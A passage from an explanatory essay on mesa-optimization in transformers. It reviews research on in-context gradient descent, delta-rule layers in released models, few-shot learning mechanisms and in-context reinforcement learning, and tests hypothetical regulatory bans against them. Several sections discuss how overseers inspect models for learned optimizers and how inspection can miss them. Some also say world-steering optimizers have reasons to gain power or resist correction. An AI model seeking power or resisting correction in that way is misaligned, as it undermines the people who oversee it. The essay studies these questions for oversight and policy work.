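With a penalty of 0.1, the two pairs give w = 10 / 5.1, or about 1.96, and a prediction of 5.88. A two-layer network with a softmax layer for copying and a mesa-layer for fitting outperformed the seven-layer transformers. These results are for artificial sequences of numbers and don't show whether full-size language models do the same.

### When training reaches gradient descent

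If a model's training determined whether it contained an optimizer, an overseer might not need to look inside the model. Theorists have worked out some simple cases.

Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, studied a single linear attention layer on random regression tasks. They proved that the best possible weights make it take one step of preconditioned gradient descent, which uses larger steps in directions where the inputs vary less. If each input consists of d independent numbers from a standard normal distribution and the prompt has n examples, their formula reduces to a single step size:

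1 / (n + d + 1)

For two examples with one input number each, the best step size is therefore 1/4. On the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), this gives w = 2.5, which overshoots the correct value of 2. A step size of 0.2 would have given exactly 2. The layer can't adjust its step size to each prompt, because training has fixed it in the weights at the value that works best on average.

Training doesn't always find the best weights. For networks with many layers, Ahn and colleagues proved only that some of the points where training could settle correspond to several steps of gradient descent. In *Can Looped Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-Step Gradient Descent for In-Context Learning?*, Gatmiry, Saunshi and colleagues (2024) proved a stronger result for networks that apply the same layer repeatedly. They showed that the best weights carry out several steps and that training approaches those weights,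 at least when the inputs vary equally in all directions and training starts from suitable weights.

The results for next-item prediction are more mixed. In *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers*, Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2024) analysed one linear attention layer on sequences in which a hidden matrix produces each item from the last. They assumed convenient starting weights and found a condition on the first item under which the trained layer performs exactly one step of gradient descent. The condition holds, for example, if the numbers in the first item are independent draws from the same normal distribution centred on zero. But even when the condition holds, the trained layer can fail to predict the next item correctly, as it does when that distribution is standard normal. They also proved that without the condition, training generally does not lead to ordinary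 gradient descent.

So two developers could use the same architecture and training objective, and only one might end up with a model that performs gradient descent, because their data differed. A regulator could not tell whether a model does this from a description of the training method.

Later papers have extended the theory to other tasks and to more realistic networks. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) proposes that transformers may learn classification through kernel gradient descent, which compares examples using a similarity function. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) covers logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. *Transformers as Cross-Task Learners* (2026), which reviews this research, reports that softmax attention trained from random weights can also learn to approximate a form of gradient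 descent, and describes evidence that transformers can use faster methods resembling Newton's. The guarantees are still narrow. For example, *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement* (2026) extends the approach to learning from rewards, but its proof that training succeeds applies only to linear attention and only when training starts close to the best solution.

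### Layers designed to learn from the prompt

Engineers also build this kind of learning into networks on purpose, largely to save memory. Softmax attention keeps the keys and values of all earlier tokens, so its memory grows with the text. Linear attention can keep a running total S instead. It adds value × key to S for every new token and multiplies S by the query to produce an output. S takes up the same amount of memory however long the text is, but the numbers in it grow each time an example is repeated, even if the repeat adds no information.

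The delta rule, which Widrow and Hoff published in 1960, corrects for this. The layer uses S to predict the value from the key, then changes S in proportion to the error:

S := S − b × (S × k − v) × k

When the keys and values are lists of numbers, S is a matrix and the last k becomes kᵀ, the same list written as a row. Von Oswald and colleagues show in the MesaNet paper that this update is one step of gradient descent on the squared error for the latest pair. With the same two pairs, S starting at 0 and b set to 0.2, the first pair moves S to 0.4. For the second, the layer predicts 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, but the value is 4, so the correction moves S to 1.68. The prediction for the query 3 is then 5.04.

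If the pair (2, 4) appears again, the layer already predicts 3.36, so S rises only to 1.936. A plain running total with the same scaling would have reached 2 after the first two pairs, which happens to be correct, but the repeated pair would push it to 3.6.

A network called DeltaNet uses this rule, and a later version, Gated DeltaNet, also lets old information fade. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models, notes that Gated DeltaNet must scale its keys to a standard length to remain stable. Without this scaling, a correction could increase the error. In the example, this would happen with a key of 2 and any b above 0.5.

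Other designs do more optimization per token. In a test-time-training layer, a small neural network replaces S, and the layer updates that network's weights by gradient descent as it processes the text. These weights last for only one text, so they function more like activations than like the weights that developers freeze. MesaNet uses a version of the mesa-layer that can run efficiently on modern chips. For each token, it runs a solver that improves its answer step by step until the error is small enough, so some texts take more steps than others. With zero steps, the layer reduces to ordinary linear attention with fading. Von Oswald and colleagues found that MesaNet still did worse than transformers at recalling details from the prompt.

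Companies now use delta-rule layers in the language models they release. Qwen3-Next, from the Chinese company Alibaba, combines Gated DeltaNet with full attention (vLLM, 2025). FriendliAI's *Qwen3 Next 80B A3B Instruct* describes a model with 36 Gated DeltaNet layers and 12 full-attention layers. Alibaba Cloud credits this mixture for the model's results on long texts. *What Broke & Why* reports that full attention also makes up a quarter of the layers in Alibaba's later Qwen3.5. Documentation from the cloud company Vultr describes Qwen3.8, which has 2.4 trillion weights, as another mixture of Gated DeltaNet and attention.

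Moonshot, another Chinese company, has done something similar. Its technical report *Kimi Linear* introduced Kimi Delta Attention, which extends Gated DeltaNet by letting different parts of the memory fade at different rates (*Linear Attention Architectures*, 2026). Kimi's announcement of Kimi K3 (2026) presents this mechanism as one of the foundations of the model, which has 2.8 trillion weights. According to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, 69 of the model's 93 layers use it. Moonshot kept all 69 in the successor, K3.1 Pro, whose weights it released in November 2026.

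A layer can run gradient descent on an objective that doesn't guide the model in any straightforward way. In *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention*, Liu, Elflein and colleagues (2026) examined test-time-training layers, which are supposed to memorise the link between keys and values through inner updates that reduce an error. The researchers reversed the direction of these updates, so that each one increased the error, and retrained the models from scratch. A language model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, improved slightly from 16.43 to 16.19, and an image classifier's accuracy rose from 79.34% to 79.61%. In models trained the normal way, running extra inner steps usually reduced the inner error but made the final results worse.

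Liu and colleagues explain this by showing that a broad class of these layers is mathematically a form of linear attention, in which the surrounding weights can cancel a change of sign. In the first example, reversing the sign would change the attention sum from 3 to −3, and a later weight of −1 would change it back. Liu and colleagues tested only some designs, and their experiment doesn't show that reversing the delta rule in Kimi K3 would be harmless. But it is a real case of the problem with the maze program's misnamed "my_maximizer" function. An inspector could find a clearly stated objective in the code and still be wrong about what the layer contributes.

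### Learned and built-in optimizers

The 2023 next-item study uses the established term for a learned optimizer to stress that training, rather than the designers, produced the algorithm. A legal ban that copied this distinction would treat some networks differently even though they give the same answer to every prompt. Suppose two companies each have a network with one linear attention layer, and both layers carry out the same gradient step. One company got its weights by training, and the other typed them in from the published formula. A ban on learned optimizers would forbid only the trained network.

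Von Oswald and colleagues identified an algorithm in trained transformers and then designed a layer, the mesa-layer, that carries it out more effectively. A company whose model failed an inspection for learned optimizers could likewise design a layer to carry out the optimizer the inspector found, and the new model might pass with a stronger optimizer than the original.

The designers of a mesa-layer choose only the general form of its objective, so their choice is a weak reason to treat built-in optimizers more leniently than learned ones. The layer's keys and values come from trained weights, so training determines what it predicts and from what. Gated DeltaNet's fading rate and the size of its corrections also depend on trained weights. The designers know that the layer reduces a squared error, but not necessarily what that error measures. By contrast, the researchers could state the objective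 of the trained regression layer exactly once they had read its weights. Safety depends on whether somebody knows the objective, and whether the optimizer was built in or learned is only a rough guide to that.

The broad ban avoids the problem by covering any kind of internal search, but it also forbids much more. If a gradient step counts as search, the ban would forbid Qwen3-Next and Kimi K3 because of their published architecture, before anyone had examined what they do. A regulator could try to exempt them by allowing only one step per token, but MesaNet's legality would then depend on a setting of its solver. Such a limit seems to serve little purpose, since a more exact fit to the same examples is not obviously more dangerous.

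### What the three rules decide

The broad ban forbids the trained regression transformers if gradient descent on a handful of examples counts as search. Forbidding them has little benefit, because they only fit a simple model to the prompt and use it to predict a number, and the worst possible result is a wrong prediction. In Hubinger's terms, they are harmless models in the buffer that the broad ban creates.

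The world-state rule permits these transformers because the squared error compares predictions with numbers already in the prompt, and nothing in the calculation depends on what happens after the network answers. The horizon rule permits them too, because the fitting uses examples the network has already received and serves only the next prediction.

Both verdicts apply to the fitting procedure, not necessarily to a model that contains it. Moonshot designed Kimi K3 partly for long coding projects and warns that the model may make unexpected decisions on a user's behalf. If K3 plans towards distant goals, it could break the horizon rule even though its delta-rule layers alone do not.

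An overseer could check the regression networks because the researchers had unusual advantages. They had written down the exact weights they were looking for before they examined the trained ones. The smallest networks had a single layer and no softmax, so they could compare the two sets of weights directly. They had also generated the data themselves, so they knew the hidden rule behind every prompt, could calculate each intermediate result that a probe should find, and could test prompts unlike those in training. Built-in layers are even easier to detect, since anyone with the architecture can count them.

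These advantages shrink quickly as networks grow. With six layers, the researchers already could not easily interpret their compact description of the network, and they relied on probes, which can find information that a network does not use. They were also looking for one particular algorithm, while an overseer enforcing the broad ban would have to rule out every optimization algorithm. Zheng and colleagues' proof means that a network trained on much the same task may well fail to match ordinary gradient descent, and such a network could still be running a different optimizer.

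## Few-shot learning in full-size language models

Unlike the small regression networks, full-size language models learn from ordinary text, and nobody knows in advance what procedure their weights should contain. In the discussion of the post *Paper transformers learn in context by gradient descent*, the regression study's first author limited his claim to attention-only networks on the simple problems he had studied. He was still looking for a way to test pretrained language models.

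Few-shot learning is in-context learning from a few worked examples. Researchers have explained it in at least four ways: as gradient descent, copying, Bayesian inference, or the use of a compact encoding of the task. Only gradient descent is clearly optimization, so whether the broad ban covers few-shot learning depends heavily on which explanation is right.

### Four explanations

Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, applied the gradient-descent explanation to real language models. They simplified attention by leaving out softmax, then separated the contribution of the examples from everything else. If keys and values are single numbers, the output for a query q is

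W₀ × q + Σ vᵢ × kᵢ × q = (W₀ + Σ vᵢ × kᵢ) × q

where W₀ stands for what the layer does without examples. On the right-hand side, the examples appear to have changed W₀, much as further training would. Dai and colleagues therefore describe few-shot learning as implicit finetuning. (Finetuning is extra training of a finished model on a particular task.) However, the algebra works for any values vᵢ, whether or not they measure an error.

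The copying explanation relies on induction heads. An attention layer contains several heads, each of which does its own weighing and mixing. An induction head continues a repeated pattern, so after [A][B] ... [A] it predicts [B]. Take the text "Ada Kovacs opened the letter. Then Ada". When the model processes "Kovacs", a head in an early layer looks one position back and records that "Ada" came before. At the second "Ada", a head in a later layer looks for a position with that record, finds "Kovacs" and predicts it. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) explains that this takes two layers because the position of "Kovacs" at first contains no information about "Ada".

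*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson et al., 2022) reports that disabling induction heads in small models impaired in-context learning, while disabling most other heads seemed to improve it. But literal copying cannot complete the French word list in Brown and colleagues' prompt, because the prompt does not contain "pomme".

Xie, Raghunathan and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, started from the training text. The sentences of a document share a topic and a style, so a model that predicts text well must infer them from what it has read so far. It can use the same skill on a few-shot prompt. An example in *Position* (2024) pairs "Gandhi was" with "Indian" and "Jefferson was" with "American", where the shared concept is nationality. *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) writes the prediction as a sum over possible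 tasks:

P(next word | prompt) = Σ P(next word | prompt, task) × P(task | prompt)

Suppose the prompt continues with "Shakespeare was", and the only possible tasks are to state a nationality or an occupation. If nationality starts with a probability of 10% and each example is nine times as likely under nationality as under occupation, the first example raises that probability to 50% and the second to 90%. "English" is then a much more likely continuation than "a playwright". Xie and colleagues tested the idea on a small artificial dataset whose documents each followed a hidden concept. Both transformers and an older type of recurrent network learned in context after training on it, and removing the concepts showed that this ability depended on them.

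The last explanation is that the model condenses the examples into a single vector, a list of numbers that represents the task. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) describes how researchers extract such a vector from a model's activations and insert it elsewhere to make the model perform the same task. With the French list, they could extract the vector after the model has read the examples, insert it while the model processes "house =" on its own, and see whether the model answers "maison". Two groups found these vectors at about the same time, and one called them task vectors while the other called them function vectors.

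### Comparisons with real gradient descent

Dai and colleagues tested their explanation on two models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion weights, using six text-classification datasets. Each model either received up to 32 examples in its prompt or was finetuned on them once, changing only the weights that produce keys and values. On average, in-context learning gave the right answer for 86% (smaller model) and 89% (larger model) of the test items that finetuning corrected. The researchers also compared the directions in which the two methods changed the attention layers' outputs, where a score of 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The average scores were 0.186 and 0.225, while random changes scored almost exactly 0.

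The overlap in corrected answers is weaker evidence than it looks. On one sentiment dataset, the smaller model answered 92.7% of all items correctly from its prompt, so it would probably have answered about that share of any subset correctly. It answered 91.8% of the items that finetuning had corrected. Finetuning itself reached only 73.9% accuracy, a large gap given that the two procedures are claimed to work similarly. On four of the six datasets, the overlap exceeded the smaller model's overall accuracy, but this may only mean that both methods correct the easiest items.

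*In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison with the smaller model and added an untrained network. An untrained network does not learn in context, so its scores cannot come from a learned optimizer. Yet its attention outputs matched finetuning at least as well as the trained model's on four of five datasets. On the same sentiment dataset, the untrained network scored 0.09 and the trained model scored 0.05. When the researchers compared changes in attention patterns instead, the trained model scored higher on three of the five datasets.

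They also found a flaw in the original scale. Dai and colleagues had adjusted all outputs to a standard length before comparing them, so two unrelated random changes of the right size would score 0.25, higher than either of the averages that had seemed to support gradient descent. Without the adjustment, the trained model's average fell from 0.187 to 0.102.

The architecture is another obstacle, because finetuning adjusts early layers using error signals from later ones, while in a forward pass an early layer receives nothing from the layers after it. When Deutch and colleagues removed this backward flow from gradient descent, the average rose from 0.102 to 0.167. The match was still poor, but they did not rule out a looser correspondence.

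Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, studied LLaMA-7B, which has 7 billion weights. Ordinary gradient descent adds up the errors on all the examples before it changes the weights, so the order of the examples makes no difference. In one test, the researchers gave the model the same eight examples in ten different orders, and its output probabilities varied.

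This does not rule out variants that update the weights after every example. Suppose two examples give the targets 2 and 4 for the same input, 1. Starting from w = 0 with a step size of 0.5, ordinary gradient descent reaches w = 3 in either order. Updating after each example gives 2.5 if the 4 comes last and 2 if it comes first. Shen and colleagues therefore also tested two common variants of gradient descent, and in-context learning was still considerably more sensitive to order than either variant.

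They then compared the ten words that each method made most likely. In-context learning and finetuning shared fewer of these words than two runs of in-context learning did with the examples in a different order. Finetuning classified news articles with 42% accuracy when given eight examples and needed 512 to reach 69%, which the researchers describe as comparable to the accuracy of in-context learning with far fewer examples.

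Shen and colleagues also objected that the hand-built weights from the regression study would make LLaMA's key and query matrices more than 99.99% zeros, while the real matrices contain far fewer near-zero values. This objection is weaker, since many different matrices can perform the same computation. The researchers finetuned the whole model and parts of single layers but could not try every part, so they might have missed an optimizer that adjusts a small model elsewhere in the network. They concluded that the equivalence remains an open hypothesis.

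The essay *No convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation* suggests why language models may not need gradient descent for few-shot learning. GPT has already learned that Berlin is the capital of Germany, but without examples it might follow a question about the capital with more quiz questions or a rude remark about geography. The examples show that the text calls for correct answers. *Context Collapse* cites experiments in which the format of the examples often mattered more than whether their answers were correct. This result is expected if the model is recognising a task, but hard to explain if it is fitting the answers.

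### Which attention heads do the work

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with the heads that carry function vectors in 12 models with between 70 million and 7 billion weights. To find induction heads, they gave each model a random sequence twice and measured which heads, during the repeat, attended to the token that had followed the current one the first time. To find function-vector heads, they recorded each head's average output on normal prompts, then inserted that average while the model processed prompts with shuffled answers. If this made the right answer more likely, the head was carrying information about the task.

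They then disabled up to 20% of the heads and tested the models on 19 tasks, with ten examples per prompt. Disabling function-vector heads greatly reduced accuracy. In models with more than a billion weights, disabling induction heads but sparing the strongest function-vector heads lowered accuracy about as little as disabling random heads. Earlier studies had probably attributed to induction heads the effects of heads that did both jobs.

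The result depends on what counts as in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues measured it by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. By that measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models with more than 345 million weights, although the difference shrank as models got larger. A regulator who wanted to exempt in-context learning from a ban, or restrict it, would have to specify which of these abilities the rule covers.

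The mechanism can also change during training. Yin and Steinhardt found that many function-vector heads began as induction heads, while no head changed in the other direction. They speculate that copying helps the network learn the more complex mechanism.

Recent theory explains in more detail how the simpler mechanism forms. Muşat and colleagues proved that in a simplified two-layer network, under idealised conditions, training never uses more than 19 independent directions of change, however many weights the network has. In their experiments, three of these were enough to form an induction head. When only those three could change, the time needed to form one grew with the square of the prompt's length. Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Attention*, analysed the first half of the mechanism, the head that copies information from the previous token. Copying appeared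 abruptly in their softmax network when the training set reached about 300 sequences, but developed gradually with linear attention.

An abrupt change is a problem for Hubinger's buffer condition, which requires training to produce harmless models that fail inspection before it produces a catastrophic one. These networks are tiny, and the copying they learn is harmless. But if more dangerous abilities can appear in the same way, an overseer could approve a model that then develops a new mechanism after training on a little more data.

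### Prompts as weight changes

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, revived the idea that a prompt acts like a change in the weights. Suppose attention passes the number 2 to the next layer without the examples and 4 with them, and that layer multiplies its input by 3. With the examples, the result is 12. Without them, the result would also be 12 if the weight were 6 instead of 3. For lists of numbers, the smallest change that does this is

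ΔW = W (a′ − a) aᵀ / ‖a‖²

where a is the output of attention without the examples and a′ the output with them. The computer never makes this change. It is only a mathematically equivalent way to get the same output.

Dherin and colleagues also write the changes from successive tokens as steps of gradient descent, but acknowledge that any sequence of changes can be written this way. A change of size G in a weight W is a gradient step with step size h if the loss is defined as −G × W / h. The gradient is then −G / h, and the step adds exactly G. Even random changes to a weight would count as gradient descent in this sense.

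The more informative evidence comes from a transformer trained on regression, where the implied weight changes reduced the error much as finetuning did and pointed in similar directions. The experiment does not show that the same is true of language models.

Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, extended the mathematics to current architectures and tested it on Google's Gemma 3 and on a Falcon model. They removed the prompt, changed the weights to compensate, and obtained almost exactly the original output probabilities. The changes had to be recalculated for every token, and infinitely many other changes would have worked equally well. One prompt was a request for a Mars weather forecast in the voice of an annoyed robot, with no examples to learn from. If an equivalent weight change were enough to violate the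 broad ban, the ban would therefore apply to practically any prompt.

### One computation, three descriptions

People can agree on the arithmetic a model performs but disagree about whether it is optimization, as with the mesa-layer, which von Oswald and colleagues designed to compute a best fit directly. Given the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), the query 3 and a penalty of 0.1, the mesa-layer predicts 5.88.

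An engineer could call this regression, since the layer finds the line with the smallest penalised error, w = 10 / 5.1, and multiplies w by 3. Another could call it retrieval. The layer weighs the stored answers, 2 and 4, by how well their keys match the query, then divides by a constant:

(2 × 3 + 4 × 6) / 5.1 = 5.88

A statistician could call it Bayesian inference. If the initial distribution of w is bell-shaped and centered on 0, and the examples contain noise, then 10 / 5.1 is the average value of w given the examples. The penalty is the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the initial distribution.

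Researchers also switch between these descriptions. *Understanding Emergent In-Context Learning from a Kernel Regression Perspective* (2023) starts from Xie and colleagues' Bayesian model and treats in-context learning as kernel regression, which averages known answers, weighting each by how similar its input is to the query. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (Yao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) proves a more general equivalence. In models with fixed features, linear outputs and a squared-error objective, adjusting the parameters to the context and routing information through the network both amount to a form of kernel regression.

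A developer could therefore tell a regulator that its model retrieves similar examples, while the regulator's own expert testified that it minimises an error, and both would be right. Under the broad ban, the model would be legal on the first description and illegal on the second, and further inspection of the weights would not determine whether it is legal.

### Two narrower definitions

One way to make the ban more precise is to count a network as an optimizer only if it explicitly represents an objective. The 2019 definition already mentions such an objective, but a stricter version would require the network to compute a score or an error for its candidates and use the result to decide what to do next. Another way is to require that the network refine the same candidate at least twice. Stacked attention layers can meet this requirement because repeating the attention step can produce further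 gradient steps, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes.

| Mechanism | Explicit objective required | Repeated improvement required |
|---|---|---|
| Induction head | Spared | Spared |
| Function vector | Spared, unless the task code counts as an objective | Spared |
| Bayesian weighing of tasks | Caught if the network scores each task and uses the scores | Caught if it revises the scores with each example |
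| One attention layer, one gradient step | Spared | Spared |
| Several layers that shrink the remaining errors | Probably caught | Caught |
| Delta-rule layers in Qwen3-Next and Kimi K3 | Probably caught | Caught |
| MesaNet's solver | Caught | Caught if it takes more than one step |
| Mesa-layer that computes the best fit directly | Probably spared | Spared |

A ban that counts only search with an explicit objective as optimization would not cover the mechanism that seems to matter most for few-shot learning. It also would not cover Demski's example of a network that uses calculus to find the most profitable output without comparing alternatives. Inspectors could still disagree about function vectors, which represent tasks and change what the model does when inserted. An inspector might reasonably take such a vector for an objective, although nobody has shown that the model scores candidate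 answers against it.

Requiring repeated improvement makes the rule too broad, because on a loose reading it covers nearly every transformer. Deutch and colleagues draw on research in which a language model refines its next-word prediction from layer to layer, and the prediction is often already good at an early layer. To exclude this ordinary refinement, the rule would have to specify how improvement is measured, which would again require an explicit objective.

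A ban that imposed both requirements would probably forbid the delta-rule layers that correct Kimi K3's memory, but permit a mesa-layer that fits the same kind of data more exactly in one calculation. A developer could comply by replacing many small steps with a formula, without making the model any safer.

### Few-shot learning under the three rules

It is uncertain whether the broad ban would permit the French word list, but the evidence leans towards yes. Function-vector heads account for much of few-shot accuracy, and no test on pretrained models has found a search behind it. But the largest model tested had about 7 billion weights, while Kimi K3 has 400 times as many, and most of the tasks were familiar ones. If the examples in a prompt follow a rule that was not in the training data, the model can't rely on recognising a known task and may have to compare possible rules. An overseer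 can show that a group of heads matters by disabling it, but this does not rule out a search elsewhere in the model.

The world-state rule and the horizon rule both permit the model to complete the list, since it does not have to consider what happens after it answers, but the result could differ for another task. If the prompt contained fundraising letters, each with the amount it had raised, the model might use the same heads to recognise that it should write a letter that raises a lot of money. Recognising this would comply with both rules, but writing the letter might break the world-state rule if the model chose its words for their effect on donors. An overseer who had identified the function vector would know the task, but not how the model chose the words.

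## Language models that learn from rewards in the prompt

The fundraising letter succeeds only if donors respond to it, while the French word list is right or wrong regardless of its effects. Some commenters drew a similar distinction when the papers on gradient descent inside transformers appeared, pointing out that the optimizers in those networks only fit a model to the examples in the prompt. A system has a reason to gain power or resist correction only if its objective depends on what happens in the world, so an optimizer that just looks for the x that minimizes (x² − 2)² is no threat. Most of the worry therefore concerns optimizers that grade possible outputs by their consequences.

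This reply favours the world-state rule over the broad ban, but it concedes that the discovery of the fitting procedures weakened the hope that internal optimization is too inefficient for training to produce. One can still hope that training favours optimizers that fit data over optimizers that steer the world. One commenter predicted that researchers would find the second kind in transformers trained on records of actions and rewards.

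Every output has some effect on the world, if only on the person who reads it, so the world-state rule has to depend on why the model produces the output. For example, a forecast of rain may increase umbrella sales. The forecast complies with the rule if the model would have made the same one with no readers, but not if the model exaggerated the chance of rain to sell more umbrellas.

### Trial and error with fixed weights

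Reinforcement learning usually changes a system's weights so that its policy (its way of choosing actions) earns more reward. In-context reinforcement learning keeps the weights fixed and puts the record of earlier actions and rewards in the prompt, so any improvement must come from the growing record.

*In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (Laskin, Wang and colleagues, 2022) showed that a transformer trained only to predict actions can learn from rewards in its prompt. The researchers ran ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithms on many tasks and saved the complete histories, from poor early attempts to later successes. They then trained the transformer to predict each action from the history before it. Because the algorithms improve over the course of these histories, the transformer has to account for that improvement to predict the next action accurately.

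One task was a bandit with ten levers and 100 pulls. During training, 95% of the time, the odd-numbered levers were more likely to give a reward. The test reversed this in favour of the even-numbered levers, so a network that had only memorised that odd levers give more reward would have failed. The transformer did nearly as well as the algorithm that had produced its training histories, which favours levers that have given high rewards or that it has seldom tried.

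Another task had an invisible key and an invisible door in a room of 81 squares, which allows 6,561 combinations of positions. Training covered fewer than 2,000 of them, yet the transformer came close to the best possible performance when tested on mostly new ones. An identical network trained only on expert play, which showed no learning, failed to improve in most settings. In the room tasks, the transformer needed a record of two to four attempts in its prompt to learn well.

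Laskin and colleagues also trained a transformer on every tenth attempt from the histories, so that the player seemed to improve in larger jumps. The transformer then learned new tasks from less experience than the algorithm it had copied, which shows that a model trained to predict a system's behaviour can learn faster than that system.

A programmer can turn such a predictor into an actor just by carrying out its predictions. *Scaling Algorithm Distillation for Continuous Control with Mamba* (2025) describes how the model interacts with a new task by predicting one action after another, and so fills its own context. The commenter's prediction had thus partly come true, since these transformers earn rewards by acting. It is unclear whether they also search internally, because a fixed habit of repeating rewarded actions could explain some of the improvement, but the world-state rule applies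 in either case.

### Rewards in the prompts of language models

Laskin and colleagues trained their networks on histories of learning. *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary language models could learn from rewards in the prompt without such training. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 played a game with five buttons, one of which paid out 60% of the time and each of the others 40%. The prompt described the game and listed the results so far.

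GPT-4 played 20 games of 500 rounds each with the most basic prompt. In more than 60% of them, it stopped pressing the best button after the early rounds and never tried it again, so it got no further results that could reveal the mistake. With some other prompts, the model failed in the opposite way and pressed all the buttons about equally often until the end.

The only combination that worked used GPT-4 with a hint to explore, step-by-step reasoning, no randomness in the choice of words, and a summary of each button's press count and average reward. In 40 games of 200 rounds, this version ignored the best button throughout the second half in only 3% of games. Replacing the summary with a plain list of results raised that figure to 12%.

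These models are now several generations old. In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) obtained much stronger results from GPT-4.1 on harder tasks. After each attempt, their program added the answer and its score to the next prompt, with the word "Reward" before the number. Instructions to try something different alternated with instructions to give the best answer the model could, based on its earlier scores.

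In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24, as in 1 × 2 × 3 × 4. GPT-4.1 scored its own steps from 0 to 3 according to how likely they were to lead to 24. Within 50 attempts it solved 90% of 100 problems at least once, or 84% if it decided for itself when to try something new. Without the record of scores in its prompt, repeated attempts solved 49%, even though the researchers used the true answer to pick the best attempt.

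The improvement was smaller when Song and colleagues set every reward to zero, or kept only the last three attempts in the prompt. They also asked the model to write abstracts for scientific papers published after its training data ended, and rewarded overlap with the real abstracts. The scores kept rising over 200 rounds, while those of other methods levelled off. The model could not have remembered these abstracts, so the rising scores are good evidence that it learned from the rewards.

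The advantage did not hold for Qwen3-32B in its reasoning mode on problems from the AIME, an American mathematics contest. The model solved 80% of them when it received rewards and 83% when it instead revised its answers using its own written criticism.

Song and colleagues also examined the attention heads in Qwen3-32B as it wrote stories. In 597 of the 2,048 heads, the amount of attention to earlier attempts was significantly correlated with the rewards those attempts had received. That is about six times as many heads as chance would produce. Some heads attended more to the successes and others to the failures. This shows that information about rewards affects what the network attends to, but a correlation does not establish that these heads cause the improvement. The researchers call their evidence for reinforcement learning a "duck test" because it rests mainly on the model behaving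 as a reinforcement learning algorithm would.

Later research still finds weaknesses. *When Do We Need LLMs?* (2026) describes bandit tests from 2025 in which language models explored too little, favoured options that were frequent or currently ahead, and failed to act on what they knew. *Semantic Bandits* (2026) attributes a bias in exploration to semantic priors, the associations a model already has with the words in the prompt. For example, a model might pull a lever labelled "jackpot" more often than its payouts justify. These weaknesses limit how much reward a model earns, but a model that tries to earn reward breaks the world-state rule however well it does.

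### Two levers, two uses

Suppose a prompt lists the results of six pulls on a machine with two levers. Lever A paid 1, 0, 0 and lever B paid 1, 1, 0, so their average payouts are 1/3 and 2/3. If the prompt asks which lever the player will pull next, B is a good answer because people tend to prefer what has paid better. If it asks the model to pull a lever, the answer is again B, based on the same averages. The world-state rule permits the forecast but forbids the pull, assuming the payout counts as part of the world.

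The overlap is exact for a more careful player that uses Thompson sampling, one of the standard algorithms that Krishnamurthy and colleagues compared with their models. Thompson sampling pulls each lever with the probability that it is the best one. If every payout rate was equally likely beforehand, B has about a 76% chance of being the better lever after the six results. The algorithm therefore pulls B about 76% of the time, and a perfect predictor of this player assigns B the same probability. If a programmer chooses each pull at random using the predictor's probabilities, the predictor plays exactly as the player does.

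An overseer who probed the model's activations might find both averages, but they would be there in either case. The wording of the two questions might leave other traces that reveal which task the model is doing. The overseer would not have even that clue with Laskin and colleagues' transformers, because a history of somebody else's pulls has the same format as a history of the model's own. The verdict depends on whether anything connects the output to the machine.

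### Flint's account of optimization

A precise rule must define what counts as steering the world. *Defining optimization*, an outline of research on the foundations of agency, acknowledges that optimizing systems have no accepted formal definition, and that even an accepted one might not settle real cases.

*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) proposes defining an optimizing system as one that tends to move from a wide range of starting points towards a small set of target states, and continues to do so when disturbed. Its first example is a program that finds the square root of two by gradient descent. If someone overwrites the program's current estimate while it is running, later steps bring the estimate back towards the square root of two. A network that identifies faces in a single forward pass is an AI system but not an optimizing system under this definition.

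In the lever example, the model, the machine and the program connecting them can be treated as one system whose target is to pull the better lever. Suppose the model always pulls the lever with the higher average payout, and somebody secretly stops B from paying. After three more failures, B has paid out on 2 of 6 pulls, which equals A's average of 1/3. After a fourth, B's average is 2/7 and the model switches to A, so the system has corrected for the disturbance. A predictor that answers once and stops is more like the face recogniser, because there is no continuing process to correct.

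The definition would need two changes to serve as the world-state rule. First, it would have to require a target outside the computer, because it currently counts the square-root program as an optimizing system even though that program's target is only a number in memory. Second, it would have to cover single actions. A model that calculates the most effective email, sends it and shuts down may have changed the world a great deal, but the definition would exclude it because it has no later steps in which to recover from a disturbance.

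Flint also considers Filan's example of a liver, which helps its owner earn money. The person and the surrounding economy form an optimizing system that needs the liver, but Flint thinks there is no general answer to whether the liver is the part doing the optimizing. There may also be no general answer for a model that supplies two averages to a program that pulls levers.

### Agents that would adapt

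*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents roughly as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets a price to maximise profit would choose another price if it knew its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to block a pipe would not change its shape if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent.

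Under this definition, a thermostat is not an agent, because it would not adapt if somebody changed the heater so that it cooled the room. The thermostat together with its design process is an agent, because its designers would have built it differently had they known about the change. For the same reason, Kenton and colleagues say that a policy learned by reinforcement learning is generally not an agent once its weights are frozen, while the training process is.

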